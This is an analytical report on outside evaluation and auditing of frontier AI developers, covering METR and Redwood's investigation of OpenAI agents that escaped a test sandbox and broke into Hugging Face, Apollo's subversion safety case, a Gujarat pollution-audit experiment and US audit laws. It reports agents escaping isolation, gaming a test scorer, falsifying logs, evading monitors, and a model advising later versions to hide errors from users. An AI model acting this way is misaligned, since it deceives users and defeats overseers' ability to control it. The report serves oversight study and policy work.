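Transformer's Shakeel Hashim concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He accepted that the new safeguards might be robust and that OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts. His larger objection was that no developer should make this decision alone. Before AISI or CAISI could use a veto, somebody would have to set a pass mark, such as no universal jailbreak within 40 hours of expert effort. The EU's code of practice suggests how long outside tests should last but doesn't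 set a pass mark.

### Six days with the agents' records

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also gained control of some of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI ran the main investigation itself, with oversight from its Safety and Security Committee and help from outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike (OpenAI, 2026). It asked two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behaviour separately.

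METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail the terms on which two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first invited the team for two days, then invited it back twice, for six days in total. METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits for its analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version.

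The team received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. OpenAI had supplied all of it, so METR had to check whether anything was missing. METR complained of gaps after the second visit, and OpenAI provided a broader set of transcripts. METR then picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. Financial auditors similarly trace a sample of deliveries to the accounts to check whether a company recorded every sale.

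METR concluded that it had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. For a share near 90 per cent, a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100)). Coverage at that level is good for an account of what most of the agents did, but the missing activity could still include a rare and important action.

Some of the surviving records were also false, because the agents had experimented with falsifying their own logs. METR found small, obvious falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. It saw no sign that an agent had successfully rewritten a log afterwards, but could not rule this out.

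Three people could not read all this material in six days, since many transcripts were millions of tokens long. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR checked samples by hand, found errors and expected that there were more. Using another developer's model on OpenAI's premises would have reduced the risk of one copy hiding another's misconduct, though that model might have been less capable.

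### What the August reports could settle

METR and OpenAI published separate reports on 26 August. METR's report describes the week of the attack in detail, including how many agents took part and how they divided the work. It also gives their likely motive, which was to find ways to fool the program that scored their test. OpenAI's report covers the full two months of the agents' activity in less depth.

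OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company conceded some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

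METR could not examine why the warning went no further, because the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation. The scope also excluded earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's systems and the planned repairs. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told The New York Times (republished in The Indian Express) that this break-in was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in the blog post *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report contained little self-examination of its decisions and safety culture.

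The cause is uncertain too. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication arose from training agents to work together. One of its researchers gave METR a similar suggestion, but METR was not allowed to pursue the question. Anyone judging whether it could happen again therefore has to rely on OpenAI's explanation of the cause and its claim that the repairs will work.

METR admitted, as it had in its spring report on four developers, that its relations with companies had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. This time it worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators after future incidents, but it stands by its conclusions.

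Transport accident investigators do not need a company's permission to investigate. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, has legal authority to investigate plane crashes. It can demand records and chooses its own questions, and no manufacturer can limit an investigation to one week of events. Manufacturers contribute technical experts but do not write the findings. The board cannot order design changes, so its influence, like METR's, comes mainly from what it publishes.

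Such investigations often take a year or more. The Decoder reports that METR accepts that a full inquiry into an AI incident, covering what role particular training runs played and whether the fixes address the cause, could take weeks or months. OpenAI's worry about trade secrets is real, but Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI employee, points out that nuclear and aircraft companies also have intellectual property and still give outsiders access.

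California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit may reveal more than an invited investigator could, because a court can order a company to hand over documents and an invited investigator cannot.

### Three dismissals

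Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR.

Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes he was really fired because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies leaking any, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment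 to safety* (2026).

OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers' public letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising concerns. In the same statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes in full, they also promised contracts with outside assessors within weeks.

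Public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not identified the information involved and considers further public argument unproductive. An employee whose job includes talking to METR could still share something he should not, but a company could also use a vague confidentiality rule to remove a critic.

The dispute matters to a validator because staff know which records exist and where the problems are. During the Hugging Face investigation, several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May, well before the period that METR's transcripts covered. Wang warned that employees would conclude that working closely with outside safety groups could cost them their jobs. They could conclude this even if OpenAI's account is correct, because colleagues who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations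 are safe. A written list of what staff may tell an assessor would help, particularly if someone outside their management settled disputes about it.

### The agreements of 16 November

Six weeks later OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. This table draws on ITPro's report, OpenAI's descriptions and Apollo's account of its own terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the last two at length.

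| Assessor | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and would safeguards detect it? | Selected models, training data and records, monitoring systems and approved staff, for a team of six over four months | Two reports |
| Goodfire | What does a model's internal activity reveal about problems in training? | Its researchers work inside OpenAI and analyse models with Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
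| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests and monitors missed? | Versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | What do OpenAI's alignment tests after initial training miss? | The tests themselves | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |

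In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model's successful attempts at tasks, so a model that cheats undetected can learn to cheat more. METR can set its own priorities within the one run it is examining, which gives it more freedom than it had in August, when OpenAI fixed the questions in advance.

METR has also provisionally agreed to reassess OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. In a pilot between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood found several ways for agents to avoid the monitors. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary in which the reviewers could not independently disclose redactions. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches. AISI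 had likewise not verified OpenAI's fixes for GPT-5.5. METR could begin the new assessment by attacking the patched system.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its main audience is OpenAI's own staff, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. In ISO/IEC's terms, contract work under OpenAI's control would be a first-party check. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

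### Apollo's four claims as parts of a safety case

A safety case divides a claim that is too broad to test directly into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. It must also include an argument that the smaller claims together support the broad one. A reviewer can then challenge a particular piece of evidence or step in the reasoning. OpenAI says the November assessments complement its own safety cases for training and internal use.

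For Apollo, the broad claim might be that OpenAI's models are not secretly undermining their developers' control. Apollo calls such behaviour subversion and will assess four narrower claims about it. The last two columns give examples of how an assessor could test each claim.

| Apollo's claim | Possible evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Training attempts, with the model's reasoning and the reward for each | The model earned high rewards after disabling a check |
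| Strong tests do not elicit subversion | Scenarios that give the model a motive and an opportunity | The model sabotages a task when it believes nobody is watching |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Logs of work by OpenAI's own agents | An agent changed a monitor's settings without permission |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Planted examples that the monitors should catch | Monitors miss examples that human reviewers recognise |

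The first claim matters because, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave notes advising later versions to hide errors from users. The second is hard to establish because models may behave differently when they detect a test, as earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI found.

The third claim depends on the fourth. If monitors detect each attempt with probability d, the chance that they miss all of k independent attempts is

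(1 − d)ᵏ

If the chance of detecting each attempt is d = 0.9, three independent attempts would all go unnoticed 0.1% of the time. If d = 0.2, all three would go unnoticed about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), so an empty log would be weak evidence that no attempts occurred. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a model that finds one way to hide its reasoning can use it every time. An assessor should therefore measure the detection rate before treating clean logs as reassuring. Apollo plans to report on training incentives first and cover the other three claims in a second report, so readers will at least see the logs and the evidence about detection together.

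Even if all four claims hold, a model might behave well in training, in tests and in its current work, then act differently when OpenAI gives it new permissions. The safety case would therefore need a fifth claim, that future use will resemble past use in the ways that matter. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, so OpenAI would have to renew the argument when any of these changed.

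### What employees may tell an assessor

On 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Korbak called the September pledge an overpromise that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back". Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and their questions but agreed that the terms fell short of the pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the September White House accord, in which AI companies accepted independent assessments, and did not mention Altman's promise.

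OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right about the pledge, because an ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without asking for approval. The narrower access could still answer narrow questions well. Apollo, for example, needs training records far more than Slack to test its first claim. But an assessor that sees only what it knew to request is unlikely to discover that it asked the wrong question, which is why Von Arx values interviews. Anthropic's arrangement with METR also limits access, through three tiers, but allows redactions only in set categories.

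Apollo may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. It may publish what it learns from those conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds there. If the records are unclear, it can ask OpenAI to attest that the outage happened. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo cannot publish the engineer's account, but it can disclose the refusal and explain how that weakens its conclusion about internal use.

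The rule is sensible because an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. An attestation also makes the company answerable for the statement, much like the written confirmations that ISAE 3000 requires from a practitioner's client. OpenAI agreed not to withhold evidence or demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. But it may do either to protect confidential information, in which case Apollo may have to publish a conclusion without the supporting evidence.

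The rule also makes it harder to protect a source. When Apollo asks for an attestation about the weekend outage, OpenAI learns that one of a limited number of approved employees mentioned it. After the October dismissals, an engineer who knows this may decide not to mention the outage.

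## Who chooses and pays the auditor: a field experiment in India

OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own outside evaluators, just as New York employers and large EU platforms choose their own auditors. This arrangement encourages lenient reports, but leniency is hard to prove because hardly anyone repeats an audit to check it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The economists changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors at about half of 473 industrial plants, and had independent teams repeat some of the auditors' measurements.

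### How plants bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered yearly outside audits of plants with high pollution potential, because government inspections seemed unable to enforce pollution limits. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The limits were numerical, such as a maximum of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of gas from a boiler chimney. The board could fine or close a plant that broke them.

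The plant hired and paid the auditor. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Judging by audit prices, these safeguards achieved little. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the readings. The board did not trust the reports and gave them only a cursory review.

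### The new terms

For 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the board randomly selected 233 plants for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings were.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days later.
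4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Repeating only one reading in five can still deter auditors from falsifying many readings. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and the colleges pick each reading independently, the chance that they repeat at least one false reading is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

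The researchers calculated accuracy from the error for each pollutant:

error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

They then averaged the errors. Pollution varies from day to day, so two honest readings seldom agree, but averaging tends to cancel out honest differences in opposite directions without cancelling out consistent underreporting.

### What auditors reported and what plants emitted

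Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, which allowed a direct comparison.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

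Under the old system, only 7 per cent of the particle readings that auditors reported were above the limit, compared with 59 per cent of the colleges' repeat readings. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the repeat readings did not. The auditors must therefore have invented many of theirs, because if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, the repeat readings would have shown the same cluster.

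False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from the new system attracting more honest firms.

The plants under the new system also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28 per cent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants and was mostly in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. A few extreme readings also affect the 0.21 estimate, which falls to 0.11 if the top 1 per cent are capped.

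The board's own behaviour probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. More honest audits mainly changed the behaviour of plants that could expect a severe penalty.

### Which part made the difference

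The researchers introduced the reforms as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. Testing every combination of four parts would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each. Some combinations would also make little sense. For example, if a central pool paid the auditor but the plant still chose which auditor to use, the plant could look for a lenient one.

Accuracy pay may have made auditors' reports more accurate. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began at the start of the second year. The researchers did not randomise this change, so something else that happened then could have contributed. They also found tentative evidence that repeat readings alone helped. At plants under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if the colleges had recently checked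 one of their clients.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another, because an auditor on a generous fixed fee can still take a bribe if nobody checks the readings. Gujarat adopted only some of them. In early 2015 the board began assigning auditors at random by computer and fixing their fees, which the plants still pay. It had not introduced on-site repeat readings by 2019, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) from 3ie, which supported the study. The experiment did not test this reduced version, so false reports may not fall by the same 80 per cent.

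India's national government issued its own audit rules in August 2025. The rules also assign auditors at random, but if an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report prevails, as Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* explains. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs pooled fees and repeat audits.

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubts that anyone needed a long, expensive experiment to show that auditors do better when the audited plant neither selects nor pays them, and calls the old system a very bad baseline. The criticism of the baseline is fair. A market in which audits cost less than taking the measurements has unusual room for improvement, so the same reforms would probably achieve less in a more honest market. But if the conclusion were that obvious, legislators in New York and the EU would have had less reason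 to let companies choose their own auditors.

### Credit ratings, Enron and the accounting oversight board

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and the seller of the bond often pays for the rating. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, points out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted before the 2008 financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the sellers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the seller-paid agency probably had more business at stake. The study did not randomly assign companies to agencies, so its evidence is weaker than that from Gujarat, but it is consistent with the Gujarat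 findings.

In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to upfront payment, which makes it harder for a seller to withhold the fee over a disappointing rating. Sellers could still choose the agency.

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had a further conflict because it also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron. Koivula and Tlaie write that it ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted what else auditors could sell their clients. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects their work and disciplines them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supported making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The reforms therefore added something like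 Gujarat's repeat checks, but companies still hired and paid their own auditors.

Pooled money does pay for most of the oversight. A fee on public companies and brokers provides $306 million of the PCAOB's $362.1 million budget for 2026 (SEC, 2026). Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, defended the board's value in December 2024 by pointing to flourishing capital markets, which is weak evidence because markets flourish for many reasons (Crenshaw, *Statement In Support Of The PCAOB’s 2025 Budget*). The board's 2025 interviews with more than 250 audit committee chairs are more relevant. Many chairs use its inspection reports to compare audit firms, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. That gives the firms a reason to care about inspections, but it doesn't show whether their audits became more accurate.

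An overseer can also become weaker or less independent. The PCAOB's budget fell by 9.4 per cent in 2026, after a year with fewer enforcement actions. Its new chairman spent forty years at EY, one of the largest audit firms (SEC, 2026). That experience is useful, but it is also an obvious reason to doubt his independence.

Secrecy is another weakness. The SEC's chief accountant said that the board must keep an investigation confidential until it ends, which encourages firms to delay (National Law Review, *Reading Between the Lines*, 2026). The SEC has set up its own group to pursue auditors, though the board reorganised its enforcement staff into five specialised units in November (Ceresney, June and Flinn, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*, 2026). Some researchers propose a similar board for AI auditors, and it would need protection from such delays.

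### How AI evaluators support themselves

The White House accord of September 2026 left open who should fund outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Evaluators currently use several funding models.

METR relies mainly on donations, and does not accept them from employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office, and the UK's AI Security Institute is among its funders. It accepts only free access and computing credits from AI companies. Epoch AI relies mostly on grants and donations but also receives money from large AI companies such as Google, according to its *Support us* page.

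Commercial evaluators can have closer ties to the developers they test. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside company authorised to test models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* notes that the company mainly provides AI training data, so the developers it tests could also be its customers.

An evaluator funded by donations takes no fee from the companies it evaluates, but it still depends on them for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". METR has admitted that its relations with companies influenced some of its drafting, which fits this account. Critics of plans to license private verifiers also worry about companies choosing their own verifiers.

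| Tie to the developer | Why it could soften a report | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | A critical evaluator may lose the client | Payment from a pooled fund |
| Free access and computing credits | The developer can withdraw them | Access guaranteed by contract or law |
| Repeat contracts | One developer can become most of the evaluator's business | Fixed terms, then a different evaluator |
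| Shares in the developer | Bad findings can lower their value | Sell the shares or keep the holder off the assessment |
| Staff moves | An evaluator may want a job there later | A waiting period before taking one |

Shares are a particular problem because many of the people able to assess advanced models used to work for the companies that build them. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees often cannot sell their shares for some time. Someone who holds $2 million of a developer's shares would lose $100,000 by publishing a critical report that lowered the price by 5 per cent.

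### The case for pooled payment

Koivula and Tlaie propose an industry fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would both choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would move to another company after a set period and have a protected way to report interference. Siegel-Singh wants governments as well as companies to contribute. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Anthropic has also endorsed pooled payment.

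More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have backed a different but compatible approach in an open letter. They want evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and decide for themselves what to publish, and they want developers to give several groups of evaluators the same access as their own safety staff. A developer would then gain less by excluding one group that criticises it.

The cost would be manageable. At the rate Koivula and Tlaie suggest, five companies would pay between $50 million and $250 million a year in total, less than the PCAOB's budget. Assuming a specialist costs $500,000 a year including overheads, even $50 million would pay for 100 specialists, about four times the number of technical staff METR lists on its website.

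People qualified to assess AI systems would be harder to find than auditors were in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms were working in the first year of the experiment and more wanted to join the new system than it could use. Elizabeth Barnes, who heads METR, says it has to compete directly with AI companies for staff. If only three groups can assess a particular AI risk and one has a conflict of interest, a random draw between the other two still prevents the developer from choosing, but the fund would have few alternatives if one of them did poor work.

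Assignment could also cause delays, because each new evaluator has to learn how a developer works. If this took six weeks and the fund assigned a new evaluator for every major release, about every 110 days, learning would take up 38 per cent of each term. With a two-year term it would take up about 6 per cent, and the fund could assign the evaluator before any model was ready. Duflo and colleagues also suggest terms longer than a year for complex audits. But longer terms give evaluators and developers more time to become close.

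### What a second evaluator could repeat

Repeat readings are the hardest part of Gujarat's system to copy in AI evaluation. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same methods as the auditors. AI evaluators have few methods that everyone accepts, and Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary more as tests expand from a single model to systems of several agents. Even a single team can get very different figures from the same runs, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. If a fund cut evaluators' pay whenever a second team disagreed with them, the evaluators would have a reason to report whatever they expected that team to find.

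Averaging would not solve this, because AI evaluators produce too few results. Suppose the differences between pairs of honest results have a standard deviation of 1. Over 100 independent pairs, the average difference has a standard error of 1 ÷ √100, or 0.1, so underreporting of 0.3, the level under Gujarat's old system, would be detectable. For an evaluator who completes four assessments a year, the standard error of the yearly average is 1 ÷ √4, or 0.5, which is too large to reliably detect the same bias.

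Some parts of an AI assessment are easier to repeat. A second team could rerun a fixed test on a saved copy of the model, rescore a sample of transcripts or check whether a monitor was running on the dates the developer gave. It would need much the same access as the first team, and developers currently decide who gets it. In Gujarat, plants had to use the auditor they were assigned, and the board could cut off their electricity. A pooled fund would have no comparable power over an AI developer unless the developer agreed to it by contract or a legislature imposed it.

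## Licensed verification organisations and audit laws in the United States

In 2026, two states passed laws on AI auditing. California decided to register and approve auditors without requiring any company to hire one. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year, but it does not license auditors. No American legislature has given anyone the power to assign auditors to AI developers.

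### Regulatory markets and the role of liability

California's approach grew out of the idea of a regulatory market, which Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed for AI in 2023. In such a market, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. The government might set a limit on how often a chatbot may give dangerous medical advice and leave each private regulator to design its own tests. Officials then don't have to write technical rules for a technology that changes every few months, and competition gives the private regulators a reason to improve their methods.

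Fathom's version calls the private bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, a critique by Keller Scholl, summarises both plans. Under Fathom's plan, a developer can choose to be certified by a licensed IVO in return for partial protection from some kinds of lawsuit. An IVO that fails to achieve the outcomes the government sets can lose its licence. Scholl points out that Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could impose meaningful penalties on a developer, while Fathom's IVOs could only refuse to certify it and would lose a client by doing so.

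Protection from lawsuits gives developers a reason to volunteer for certification. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the bill's first version would have given developers civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model if it had been certified by a private body designated by the state's attorney general.

Liability protection gives developers a reason to seek certification but weakens their incentive to invest in safety. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in damages, and a $5 million certificate would cut that by 80 per cent. The developer would save $35 million after paying for the certificate, so it will want one. Now suppose a safety measure would cost $10 million and prevent $20 million of harm. Without the certificate, the developer would pay for the measure to avoid $20 million in damages. With the certificate, the measure would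 save the developer only $4 million, so it would pay for the measure only if the IVO insisted. Liability protection therefore makes safety depend on how strict the IVO is, and it leaves injured people without most of their compensation.

### What remains of SB 813

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, after the bill had changed a great deal. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. This table also draws on the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) and on the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

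| Version | Public body in charge | Role of the private verifier | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general, who designates verifiers | Certifies AI models and applications | Immunity for harms that certified AI causes |
| June 2026 | A seven-member commission, which writes standards for AI systems | Judges whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum | No liability merely for failing a standard |
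| Enacted | Government Operations Agency, which writes criteria for verifiers | Assesses risks, using methods it proposes in its application | As in June, and an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence |

The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its application requirements, its criteria for designating IVOs and its procedures for suspending them. Individuals, partnerships, companies, universities and nonprofits that audit AI can apply. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. Grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, false statements in an audit report and cybersecurity lapses. Starting a year or more after designation, each IVO must report annually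 to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding.

In ISO/IEC's terms, this is close to accreditation, which Shea Brown of BABL AI wanted first. It helps a client find a competent assessor but does not determine how safe an AI system must be. The commission in the June version would have written two standards for that purpose, one for the minimum needed to comply with state law and one for systems that substantially exceeded it.

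The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It noted that established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The objection was fair, but the enacted law does not give the task to a larger group. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it must identify and consider existing standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs. But it does not have to set a pass mark for AI systems. Two IVOs could therefore use different tests, reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and both keep their designation.

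The law also explicitly makes hiring an IVO optional, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a voluntary framework. With immunity gone, a developer's main reasons to volunteer are its reputation, the demands of customers and insurers, and some help in court if something goes wrong. The planned assurance laboratories for hospitals failed partly because nobody wanted to pay for them, and IVOs could have the same problem.

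### California's register of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a covered AI audit in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, METR could probably measure a model's abilities without registering, but would probably have to register before checking whether a developer follows the safety framework required by SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law.

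To register, auditors must give the agency information and pay an annual fee. The legislature's summary of AB 1405 mentions no test of competence, so registration does not necessarily mean that an auditor is competent. Auditors must display their registration number in advertisements and give each client a report with a signed statement that the audit followed the law. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can be exempt from some disclosure and independence rules because the state's accountancy board already regulates them.

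The conflict-of-interest rules became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while taking part in the audit. A general rule still excludes anyone whose financial, business or employment ties would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, which may cover recent employees. Fixed bars would have been easier to enforce, but would have excluded some of the few people who know how advanced models work.

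When the Assembly committee considered SB 813 in July 2026, California had not yet required an independent audit of any AI system, though legislators had tried several times. An early version of SB 53 would have made large developers pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety protocols, with the results going to the attorney general. That requirement was later removed, as were the audit requirements in bills on chatbots and health care. In a letter opposing AB 1405, business groups called the supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said the field lacked standard procedures and rules of professional conduct.

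The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and what standards they must apply. California is therefore trying to establish a profession of AI auditors before it requires audits. The risk is that few firms will invest in training auditors until a law requires audits, while legislators wait for enough auditors before passing one.

Newsom has also appointed a group of experts to recommend whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to accept embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate AI audit, Jefferson Public Radio reports. As of early October 2026, their recommendations were due in November. A definition of an adequate audit would restore much of what SB 813 lost when legislators dropped the commission's standards.

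### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly independent audit, unlike the comparable laws in California and New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The bill passed with little opposition, by 52 votes to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

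Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, concerns catastrophic risk, so it does not cover biased hiring tools. Under the Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, carrying out a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

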